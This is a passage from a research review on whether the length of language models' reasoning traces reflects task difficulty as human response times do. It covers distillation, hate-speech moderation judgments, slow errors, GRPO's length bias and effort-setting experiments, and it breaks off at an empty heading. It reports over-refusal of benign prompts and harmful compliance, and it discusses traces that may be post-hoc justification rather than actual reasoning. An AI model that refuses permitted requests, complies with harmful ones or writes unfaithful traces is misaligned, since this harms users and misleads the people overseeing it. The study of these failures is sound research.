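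Their explanation in terms of training is harder to dismiss. Davidson points out that imitation can't fully explain the pattern, because many reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and lets models find their own way to them. He adds that even if models have merely learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons, trace length would still indicate which comparisons are ambiguous. For someone who only wants to know how hard a case was, the origin of the habit doesn't matter, provided that it extends to new cases.

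The link between trace length and difficulty may not extend very far. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and Stechly (2025) trained models from scratch on the working of A*, a standard algorithm for finding paths through mazes. The number of steps A* needs exactly measures a maze's difficulty. On mazes unlike the training examples, the length of the models' traces matched this number only loosely, and the mazes where the two did correlate were closer to the training examples. Palod and Stechly conclude that length depends more on how familiar a problem is than on how much computation it requires.

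Models trained only to copy maze searches are very different from DeepSeek-R1, so this result doesn't refute the findings about people's response times. But it is a serious warning for safety research, because attackers deliberately phrase requests in ways developers did not anticipate. A long trace on such a request might mean that the request was borderline, or only that it was unusual.

### Traces as performance

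Yueqing Hu objected in a letter that the text of a trace may be scaffolding that helps the model reach a good answer without describing the computation that produced it. If so, counting the trace's tokens would measure how much scaffolding the model wrote.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* gives independent evidence that models sometimes write more than they need. It used probes to find traces in which the model kept writing after its final answer could already be decoded from its activations. How often this happened depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping traces early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

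De Varda's group replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to track how much thinking a problem takes. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct, and that the real computation probably doesn't happen in language. People's descriptions of their own thinking are unreliable too, but someone who talks about one problem for ten minutes and another for one sentence probably found the first harder.

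If a model decided everything before it started writing, and then added a paragraph of justification for each rule that might apply, its traces would play no part in its decisions. They would still be longer for requests that touch several rules, and those requests might well be the difficult ones. The reply therefore works for difficulty, but it doesn't support the idea that a long trace shows a model making up its mind, which de Varda's group did not need.

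Hu's later work with Wang weakens the objection somewhat. In the carrying result, trace length follows the problem's structure more closely than it should if traces were only scaffolding. In that case, length should follow structure only loosely, or through crude cues such as the length of the question. Hu and Wang say explicitly that the result doesn't settle whether traces are faithful.

### A shared cost without a shared mechanism

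Marin Dujmović's letter argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared a bird with a car. Both take longer to cover longer distances, but they move by different mechanisms. Similarly, a correlation between people's response times and the number of tokens models write can't show that people and models reason by the same method.

De Varda's group agreed and said they had never claimed a shared method. They see the match as an empirical fact that needs explaining, and think the explanation may lie in the problems, some of which require more work from almost any system that solves them. Davidson likewise holds that systems with different internal workings can distribute effort similarly if each has adapted to the task.

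This exchange ended close to agreement, and it limits what safety researchers can borrow from psychology. If a model writes a long trace about a request that people also find difficult, the request was probably difficult. We can't infer that the model felt torn, overcame an impulse or did anything else that a person who answered slowly might have done.

### Models that learned by copying

The match with human times also depends on how a model learned to reason. Developers often make a cheaper reasoning model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the traces of a stronger "teacher". The teacher typically learned to reason by reinforcement learning. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), Hu and four co-authors compared 14 models, including both teachers and students, on six of de Varda's tasks.

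The students' traces still looked like extended reasoning, but they matched human times much less closely. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students, so the shared variation fell from about 41% to 12%.

The students were trained in the way Vankov and colleagues describe, by copying worked solutions that were longer for harder problems. If copying were enough to produce the teachers' correlation, the students should have come closer to it. But 0.34 is well above zero, so copying may account for part of the match. Students are also usually smaller than their teachers, which could have contributed to the drop. However, size did not predict the match in Arthur's experiment, where a model with 20 billion parameters did better than one with a trillion.

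A distilled model's long traces look much like its teacher's, which is a practical problem for anyone measuring trace length. A researcher who picks a small open-weight model because it is cheap to run may get one whose trace length is a poor guide to difficulty. They should check this on problems of known difficulty before interpreting any refusals.

### Judging pairs of hateful posts

All of these tasks have correct answers, and developers train reasoning models mainly on such problems. Safety decisions often have no agreed answer. Davidson's content-moderation experiment is closer to a safety decision because it involves judging harm under a written policy.

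Davidson created 210,000 artificial social media posts that varied in topic, slur, swearing, replies, number of likes, and the user's apparent race and gender. He showed 1,854 people 15 random pairs each and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and three smaller open-weight models.

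Davidson set the difficulty of the comparisons in advance by ranking seven levels of offensive language, from no slur to racist slurs, using ratings from earlier work. When one post in a pair contains a racist slur and the other contains none, the judge can decide from the slur alone. The judge has to consider other features, such as the topic and replies, when both posts contain the same slur. Since Davidson assigned the slurs at random, a difference in effort between the two kinds of pair must come from the slurs rather than another feature of the posts.

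People took 31% longer when both posts had the same slur, and the models wrote from 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) more tokens. When neither post had a slur, people took 69% longer than when only one post had a racist slur, and the models wrote 109% to 1,009% more tokens. The models' increases were proportionally larger than people's, and Davidson suggests that the models may be overthinking where people settle for a good enough answer.

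People in this experiment took longer when the two posts were harder to tell apart, not when the content was more severe. They were slowest when neither post was very offensive.

In Davidson's study, three people also read 200 summaries of Gemini's traces and recorded which features each summary mentioned. The topic appeared in 78% of summaries when the slurs differed and in 95% when they were the same. Replies and likes also came up more often in same-slur pairs. In one case, Gemini chose the post with more likes because "higher engagement equals higher potential harm." At least some of the extra length therefore went to additional considerations, though Davidson acknowledges that the model might have added these reasons after choosing.

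For five of the six models, trace lengths clustered around two values, one short and one long, whereas human times had a single peak. The two clusters could reflect two kinds of thinking, System 1 for short traces and System 2 for long ones. But Davidson notes that a single process would also produce two clusters if it were given a mix of easy and hard pairs, as it was in this experiment.

### Why averages track difficulty better than single traces

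For single decisions, human times and trace lengths correlate very weakly, at 0.15 to 0.19. If both measures roughly followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a pair with an above-average trace would have about a 55% chance of an above-average human time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Averaging raised the correlation, but by how much depended on how Davidson grouped the pairs.

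| Pairs averaged by | Groups | Pairs per group (mean) | Correlation, six models | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 1 | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 6 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 64 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 967 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

The last column is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could achieve given the noise in the human averages. Davidson estimated it by randomly splitting each group's human data in half and checking how well the halves agreed.

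A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that the kind of pair accounts for a share h of the variation in human times and a share m of the variation in trace lengths, that exactly the same kinds are hard for people and for the model, and that everything else is independent noise. Averaging n pairs of each kind divides the noise by n, so the expected correlation is

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{h}{h+(1-h)/n}\;\cdot\;\frac{m}{m+(1-m)/n}}$$

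With invented values of h = 0.05 and m = 0.5, the correlation for single decisions is √(0.05 × 0.5), or 0.16. Averaging over groups of 64 pairs raises it to 0.87, and averaging over groups of 967 raises it to 0.99. The model and the people are the same in all three cases. The correlation rises only because averaging removes the distractions, slow readers and odd details that hide the effect of difficulty in single decisions.

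Averaging works only if the grouped pairs have something in common. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because random grouping averages away the differences in difficulty along with the noise.

The example also shows that a correlation of 0.16 can understate how much a single trace reveals, because most of the noise comes from the human times. With m = 0.5, one trace would correlate at 0.71 with the difficulty of its kind of pair, even though it hardly predicts how long one particular person will take. Davidson's data suggest the same. The features he varied explained only about 6.6% of the variation in human times, so a predictor that captured all their separate effects would reach a correlation of only about 0.26. Correlations of 0.15 to 0.19 are respectable by that benchmark.

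The length of a single trace was also somewhat useful in practice. A model chose the same post as the person on 75% to 95% of the fifth of pairs where it wrote the least, but on only 51% to 63% of the fifth where it wrote the most. Guessing would give 50%. A moderation team that sent the longest traces to human reviewers would therefore catch many of the decisions that people might disagree with.

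Trace lengths are also noisy. Arthur first ran each model once per item, always taking the most probable next token, and on some items the models got stuck repeating themselves at great length. He then let gpt-oss-20b choose tokens partly at random, as its developer recommends, and averaged 25 runs per item. The correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55 and took 19 runs to stabilize. Some of the gain may come from the change in settings rather than the averaging. With much more randomness, the correlation was only 0.22 even after averaging 25 runs.

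The main reason not to infer difficulty from the length of one trace is that length varies between runs. The two bicycle-lock traces had the same prompt, so the difficulty of the request can't explain why one was 15 times as long as the other. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models wrote longer traces on harder questions on average, but that shorter attempts at the same question did better.

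### How hard was the request?

An evaluator can get a reasonable idea of whether one request is harder for a model than another by running each request many times with the same settings and comparing the average trace lengths. The requests should be similar in length and of a kind for which the model's traces are known to get longer as difficulty increases. The same method works for groups of requests, such as questions about locks and questions about medicines. Averaging over runs loses nothing the evaluator needs, because difficulty is a property of the request.

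Davidson's results may not apply to refusals. His judges had to pick one of two posts, and neither choice was a refusal. A model deciding whether to help with a bicycle lock judges a single request against a standard, and Davidson says researchers still need to test whether the pattern holds when people and models judge content in isolation. If it does, requests near the line between acceptable and unacceptable should get longer traces on average. Requests for a cake recipe and for a nerve agent would both be far from that line and could both get short traces, so a short average would show that the model found a request easy, but not whether the request was safe.

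## Are mistaken decisions reached faster or slower?

Models write longer traces on harder problems and get more of them wrong, so wrong answers should follow longer traces on average. Researchers have to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem to find out whether mistakes follow longer traces for any other reason.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six open-weight reasoning models on three tasks, using the data that de Varda's group had released and the human experiments behind them. H-ARC consists of the coloured-grid puzzles (4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles), INTUIT asks for physical and social inferences from short stories (1,536 attempts at 144 items), and Cortes asks two-choice questions about relations (20,052 attempts at 86 items). The models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and two gpt-oss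 models.

### Quick failures in people, long failures in models

Wang measured the gap between wrong and right answers in standard deviations of log length. On H-ARC, four of the models had at least 298 scoreable answers each, and their traces were 1.47 to 3.13 standard deviations longer for wrong answers than for right ones. For people the gap was −0.10, so their failed attempts were slightly shorter.

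The models' gaps are enormous, but difficulty probably accounts for a good part of them. QwQ-32B solved only 20 of 400 puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of 298. The few puzzles that a model solved were presumably among the easiest, which get short traces anyway. To remove this effect, Wang fitted a regression with item fixed effects, which compares attempts only with other attempts at the same puzzle:

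$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \beta_{\text{LRM}}\,(c \times \text{LRM}) + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon$$

Here t is seconds for a person and tokens for a model, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and LRM is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a person. The term γ accounts for how long each puzzle usually takes, and δ for how much each model usually writes. β is then the difference between right and wrong attempts in people, and β_LRM is how much the models' difference deviates from that. Wang also fitted people and models separately.

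| Right minus wrong, in log units | People alone | Models alone | Model difference in the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On H-ARC, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. The joint estimate is −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). The pattern is the same on INTUIT, although the human slope there could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

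Some people seem to have given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed H-ARC attempts, people made a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the human slope fell by about half. People also took longer on harder puzzles and failed them more often, which nearly cancels the effect of giving up in the overall figure of −0.10.

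### Why the Cortes result changes sign

When Wang fitted people and models separately on Cortes, right answers took longer for both groups. But in the joint fit, which used the 58 items both groups attempted, the models' slope was −0.50, so their wrong answers appeared to take longer.

The joint fit gives each item one typical length, which is the same for people and models apart from a constant factor. Only 348 of the 13,888 observations came from models, so human times largely determine what counts as typical. Suppose that people take 10 seconds on an easy item and 15 on a hard one, and that models write 500 tokens on the easy item. The expected length on the hard item is then 750 tokens. Suppose that models actually write 2,200 tokens on the hard item when they succeed and 1,800 when they fail. The failures are short compared with other models' responses to the same item, but much longer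 than the expected 750 tokens. Most of the right answers come from easy items, so their lengths are close to what is expected.

The sign could flip this way if difficulty lengthens traces more than it lengthens the time people take, as Davidson found with pairs of posts. Some of the −0.66 on H-ARC may have the same cause, so the models' separate slope of −0.27 is the safer estimate. On Cortes, each model made only five to eight errors, too few for a firm conclusion in either direction.

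### Twenty tries at the same question

Wang's data contain only one attempt per model per item, which is the study's main limitation. The models' slope therefore comes from comparing, say, DeepSeek-R1 solving a puzzle with QwQ-32B failing it, and that puzzle may simply have been harder for QwQ-32B. The slope does not show whether a model's failed attempts are longer than its own successful ones, which we would need to know to interpret the two bicycle-lock traces.

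*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* supplies the missing repetitions. The researchers ran each model 20 times on every question, left out traces that hit the length limit, and checked how often the shortest, a random and the longest trace led to the right answer. The averages over three mathematics competitions were:

| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
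|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Each comparison uses the same model and the same question, so this is much better evidence that models reason longer when they are wrong. But on the hardest third of a set of science questions, right answers took as many tokens as wrong ones or slightly more. QwQ-32B averaged 11,100 tokens for right answers and 10,600 for wrong ones.

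Very short traces can also be a sign of error. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) standardizes trace lengths within each question and reports that accuracy is highest near the typical length of a correct trace, or slightly below it, and declines for shorter and longer traces. This pattern appears only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. A model can therefore make mistakes after either too little or too much reasoning on the same question, even if its mistaken traces are longer on average.

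### Why models' mistakes are slow

When researchers pool questions, differences in difficulty explain part of the gap in length between right and wrong answers. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers to a set of math problems averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000. The paper leaves open whether the models wrote more because the questions were hard or whether the extra writing introduced errors. Comparing repeated tries at the same question rules out differences between questions, but difficulty can also change within a single try. If a model misreads the problem in the second sentence of its trace, it has a harder problem to solve for the rest of that trace.

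Wrong answers may also take longer because a model keeps searching until it finds the right answer or gives up. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding the right answer in each 100 tokens of reasoning, stops when it finds it, and guesses wrongly if it has found nothing after 1,000 tokens. It will be right 89% of the time, and its right answers will take 380 tokens on average, compared with 1,000 for every wrong answer. Comparing attempts at the same question would not remove this gap, because all the attempts are equally hard.

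The text of failed traces fits this explanation fairly well. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, R1-32B used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" an average of 352 times per wrong trace on mathematics and 95 times per right one. Wang found that failed H-ARC traces contained more hedging than successful traces of similar length, and that failed Cortes traces contained more repetition. Some of the repetition may be an artefact, because the models nominally always took the most probable next token, which Arthur found could trap them in loops. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that other models judged correct but that the model had abandoned.

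People stop thinking when more effort no longer seems worthwhile, but training may do little to make a model stop. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning as a series of steps. At each step, a model can stop, write something idle, or attempt to make progress, which succeeds with probability p. Its answer is right if it has made progress K times. When training rewards right answers and doesn't penalize length, another attempt can never reduce the reward, and they prove that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. This result holds only if the model can't detect whether an attempt has succeeded. Otherwise, it could stop at its K-th success, after K/p attempts on average, and always be right.

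Models also differ in what a long trace indicates. When Zhai and colleagues sorted answers to mathematics problems by length, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% but was 44% in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84% of the time in its longest tenth. Zhai and colleagues suggest that long traces are a sign of struggle in DeepSeek-R1 but a stylistic habit in Qwen3, though this comparison pools easy and hard problems.

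### A training rule that favours long mistakes

The training method may also reward long mistakes by accident. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a score, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length. If two of four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A wrong answer of 500 tokens then gets a penalty of 0.002 per token, while one of 5,000 tokens gets 0.0002. Among right answers, the same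 division favours short ones. Over many updates, the model learns to write shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula does not include it. They removed it from GRPO, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained a small model with each version, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and reports that training on right and wrong answers together gives longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

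Not all later methods removed the problem. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) examines GSPO, which, unlike GRPO, evaluates whole responses rather than single tokens but still divides by length. GSPO discards many more tokens from each update than GRPO does, so correct answers dominate and responses get steadily shorter during training. The paper proposes a version without the length bias. Dividing by length can therefore lengthen mistaken responses under one method and shorten all responses under another, so predicting its effect on a particular model requires knowing how that model was trained.

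The training rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *R²PO* (2026), a reference model with little or no GRPO training already averaged 281 tokens on wrong answers and 212 on right ones. GRPO raised the average for wrong answers only to 295 and left the average for right ones unchanged, although the test covered just 100 simple problems. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also produced much longer outputs on its Cortes errors in Wang's data. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to reason more concisely did not close the gap either. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that the link between length and error is stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained on worked examples. Most likely, slow errors come from hard cases and failed searches, and some training methods then exaggerate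 the pattern.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A puzzle has one kind of wrong answer, but a safety decision has two, and the same cause can affect them in opposite ways. The drift-diffusion model gives definite predictions. With the numbers from the earlier examples of a prior lean and of mixed clear and unclear cases, both at a boundary separation of 2, the mean decision times are:

| Cause | Harmful compliance, against correct refusal | Over-refusal, against correct compliance |
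|---|---|---|
| Lean to comply | Shorter (0.49 against 0.96) | Longer (0.96 against 0.49) |
| Lean to refuse | Longer (0.96 against 0.49) | Shorter (0.49 against 0.96) |
| Clarity varies between requests | Longer (0.96 against 0.68) | Longer (0.96 against 0.68) |

Long reasoning before harmful compliance could therefore come from a lean toward refusing or from variation in how clear the requests are. Long reasoning before over-refusal could come from a lean toward complying or from the same variation. An evaluator would need to measure both kinds of error to separate these explanations. If one kind followed longer reasoning than correct decisions and the other followed shorter reasoning, that would suggest a lean. If both followed longer reasoning, that would suggest variable clarity, though a model with a lean and a mix of requests could show almost any pattern in between.

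A lean makes one outcome faster, whether that outcome is right or wrong. Anything else that lengthens the traces for one outcome will produce the same pattern. If a model drafts its answer in the trace before complying, all its compliant traces will be longer, and the result will match the row for a lean to refuse. The same will happen if a model searches for a reason to refuse and complies when it finds none. A long trace before a harmful answer has at least four explanations that don't require the model to have known that it should refuse.

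Error rates suggest that models lean in different directions. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of benign ones, while gpt-oss-20b complied with 26.5% and refused 44.9%. If the models differ in their starting points, Qwen3-8B should comply with harmful prompts quickly and gpt-oss-20b slowly. But Qwen3-8B may instead have failed to recognise most of the harmful prompts as harmful. The evidence would then favour complying, and if the model started midway between the two decisions, it would take equally long to comply and to refuse.

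There is little direct evidence on length. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pooled responses to two sets of harmful prompts and found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. However, the count included the final answer, which is naturally longer when it gives harmful instructions than when it refuses. The comparison also mixed prompts of different difficulty, and it doesn't cover over-refusal because all the prompts were harmful. *RAPO* (2026) reports that safety-related sentences make up a larger share of the trace when a model refuses an attack than when it gives in. This finding concerns the content of the trace, since two traces of equal length could differ in this way.

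No published study appears to have compared the trace lengths of refusals and compliant answers to the same prompt, although suitable data exist. Ri and colleagues generated eight traces per prompt in one experiment. For both gpt-oss-20b and a distilled Llama model, Yamaguchi and colleagues had at least 32 prompts on which the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. Some of these prompts have a clear right answer, such as a request to teach someone identity theft, which the Llama model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. If token counts on such prompts differed by outcome, differences in difficulty between requests could not explain the gap.

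For many borderline requests, people don't agree on which outcome is the mistake. With the bicycle-lock request, the evaluator's label alone determines whether the error is the fast 60-token refusal or the slow 900-token answer. On requests like this, it is better to compare refusals with compliant answers without calling either an error.

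## Experiments that change how long a model reasons

When a model sets the length of its own reasoning traces, whatever made a trace long may also have affected the decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the length themselves and checking whether the decision changes too, much as psychologists told some people to hurry and others to wait. But the result doesn't show what a long trace means when the model sets the length itself.

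Suppose that a model receives 50 blatantly harmful requests and 50 borderline ones. It refuses 49 of the blatant ones, after 60 tokens each, and 20 of the borderline ones, after 900 tokens each. Now a researcher makes it write 900 tokens about every request, and it reaches exactly the same decisions. In the notation of causal inference, where do(L = 900) means that someone imposed the length,

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid L = 900) = 0.40 \qquad\qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{do}(L = 900)) = 0.69$$

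The first number describes the requests that the model wrote 900 tokens about on its own. The second describes all 100 requests. In this example, length helps predict the decision but has no effect on it. Conversely, if a model always writes about 500 tokens, trace length can't help predict its decisions, yet cutting the traces to 50 tokens might change many of those decisions.

Experiments that impose a reasoning length can show whether a model would have refused the bicycle-lock request if it had reasoned for longer, but not what it was doing when it wrote 900 tokens with no length imposed.

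### What changes along with the length

An effort setting is the easiest way to change how long a model reasons. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) explains how it works in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The software adds a line such as "Reasoning: low" to the text before the user's message, and the model has learned in training how to respond to it. No setting specifies a number of tokens.

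The effort setting also changes the style of the reasoning. Carlon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the effort level from the first 64 tokens of a trace, and it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Low-effort traces opened with more digits and mathematical operators, while high-effort traces mentioned alternative approaches more often.

With commercial models, switching reasoning on can change other settings too. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether models comply with US employment law, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 without reasoning and temperature 1 with it. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, so the researchers could not attribute the difference in behaviour to reasoning alone.

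Researchers can also ask for brevity in the prompt. In one prompt, Carlon and colleagues stated a token limit but also told the model to choose a strategy that suits the limit and to give only the final answer. In another, they asked for a very concise strategy and an early usable answer. If a model's decisions change after such a prompt, the cause could be the shorter trace, the different strategy or the hint that the user is in a hurry.

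A third method is to cut the trace off after a fixed number of tokens, close it and make the model answer. This controls the length exactly, but the model has to answer from an unfinished argument. If someone cut the 900-token bicycle-lock trace at token 60, the cut might fall after the mention of theft and before the thought that the user may own the lock. The researcher may also add text to close the trace. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the standard closing sentence is written in the model's voice and gives the user's limited time as the reason for answering early.

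Finally, developers can penalize length during training. This changes the model's parameters, so the comparison is between two different models.

### Is effort a dial or a ceiling?

Hu and Wang tested how the effort setting affects trace length. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of de Varda's tasks and divided the average token count at high effort by that at low effort. The ratio was about 1 for arithmetic. The setting made a larger absolute difference on the logic and relational problems, where traces are longer, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks.

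The correlation with human response times across tasks also barely changed, at 0.893 for low effort, 0.887 for medium and 0.892 for high. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting caps how much the model may write, and that training has already fixed how the model distributes its tokens among problems.

Hu and Wang acknowledge that if the setting barely changes the reasoning length, an unchanged correlation could mean that the manipulation failed. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, leaning only slightly towards no effect, and both models come from the same family.

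The results of Carlon and colleagues also count against the idea that the setting only caps length. They gave the same two models much harder questions, and the setting made a large difference. After 512 tokens, the lower-effort trace had finished while the high-effort trace was still running in 13.5% to 73.7% of pairs, depending on the model, the questions and the settings compared. A low cap could explain some of that. But a cap that only stopped long traces would not change how they begin, and the classifier could distinguish the settings within 64 tokens. Most likely, the setting changes how the model approaches a question, and the length also changes when the question leaves room for it, which a sum like 2 + 2 barely does.

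Changing the effort level may barely change how long a model reasons about blatantly harmful requests. If a model refuses them after 60 tokens at every effort level, comparing refusal rates at low and high effort would not test the effect of length. Researchers should therefore check how many tokens the model used at each setting. In *HireWatch*, for example, the visible reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly tripled between low and high effort, from 908 to 2,954 characters.

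### Comparing answers at the same number of tokens

Comparing final answers can mislead even when a setting clearly shortens traces, because a model that answers well with less reasoning may have reasoned more efficiently or may just have stopped sooner. To separate these possibilities, Carlon and colleagues ran each question under two conditions and compared the answers available after the same number of tokens. If a trace was still running at that point, they cut it off, closed it and read the model's probabilities for the answer letters. They used 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions from a broader academic test.

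Announcing a token limit in the prompt shortened Qwen3-14B's typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. Raising the announced limit from 512 tokens to 16,384 increased the median trace on the science questions only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. At the 512-token limit, fewer than 2% of those traces complied, and most were several times too long.

The prompt had small and mixed effects on accuracy at matched limits. Accuracy changed by −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points on the science questions, and by +2.0, +0.7, −0.9 and +0.1 points at successively higher limits on the broader test. The model wrote less with the prompt, but there is little sign that its reasoning had progressed further by a given token.

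The prompt asking for a concise strategy worked better. On the broader test, it reduced the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the share of questions that the model had finished and got right rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But when both traces were still running at 512 tokens, the concise one led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points more often, so the prompt changed the reasoning as well as its length. Its advantage was no longer clear at 2,048 tokens.

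The effort settings of the gpt-oss models gave the largest gaps. When a low- or medium-effort trace ended, its answer was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the answer from a high-effort trace cut at the same length. This makes high effort look worse, but the high-effort model was usually still working. An invented example shows how the timing of the finish can account for such a gap. Suppose that after 512 tokens, low effort has finished and high effort hasn't on half of the questions, where low effort is 25 points more accurate. On the other half, both are unfinished and low effort is ahead by 1 point. The overall gap is

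$$0.5 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 1 = 13 \text{ points}$$

of which 12.5 come from finishing sooner. The real results at 512 tokens resemble this. Pairs in which only the lower-effort trace had finished added 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead, while pairs in which both were unfinished added between −1.0 and 3.2. High effort could still be more accurate when the model was allowed to finish.

Carlon and colleagues also changed the content of the reasoning while keeping its length constant. When they replaced the trace for one question with a trace from another, accuracy fell by about 18 points in both models they tested. Random tokens lowered accuracy less, presumably because coherent reasoning about the wrong question is more misleading than noise.

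In another test, researchers cut short reasoning traces that had led Qwen3-14B to a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 20% to 30% of the time. When it could continue reasoning for a long time, it was right 27% to 38% of the time, but it still gave the original wrong answer in 36% to 56% of cases. The extra reasoning corrected some mistakes, but it often continued from what the model had already written.

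All of these questions have right answers, and none involves a conflict between helping someone and avoiding harm. Carlon and colleagues say they did not test misbehaviour.

### Cooperation falls when GPT-4o reasons in steps

Economic games are closer to moral choices. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title and main game from the 2012 work by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In its version of the public goods game, each of the four players has 100 points and must contribute all or none of them.

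GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then made it list a set number of reasoning steps before answering. Cooperation dropped by about 60% with five or six steps and did not recover with more. At 15 steps, the cooperation rate was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by a similar amount.

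A drop from 96% to 33% is far too large to be chance, but the experiment changed more than the length. The step condition required a structured output format that the researchers did not use anywhere else. When the model wrote the wrong number of steps, they prompted it again until the number was right, which selected responses by length. This selection won't have mattered much if few responses needed a second attempt.

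The content of the steps is a more likely explanation. In one five-step trial, the model compared the outcomes of contributing and keeping, and its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that has just given itself that goal will probably keep its points, even if its reasoning was short. The decline in cooperation also levelled off after five or six steps, which suggests the same explanation. If length itself reduced cooperation, the tenth and fifteenth steps should have reduced it further, but working out once that keeping the points earns more may be enough to stop a model from contributing.

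Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. In the same public goods game, the number of trials out of 100 in which each model contributed was:

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (same model, extended thinking) |

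The first three rows compare different models, which may differ in training as well as in reasoning. Only the Anthropic row switches reasoning on and off in one model, so it best isolates the effect of reasoning. Cooperation fell only slightly in that row, far less than for the other two companies whose models started out cooperative. Claude did give away less in the dictator game with extended thinking, 32% of its points instead of 41%.

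Li and Shirado see a parallel between GPT-4o and people, who were described in 2012 as giving spontaneously and becoming greedy when they calculate. GPT-4o fits that description much better than people do, because time pressure had almost no effect on people across 21 laboratories.

### Newer models in similar games

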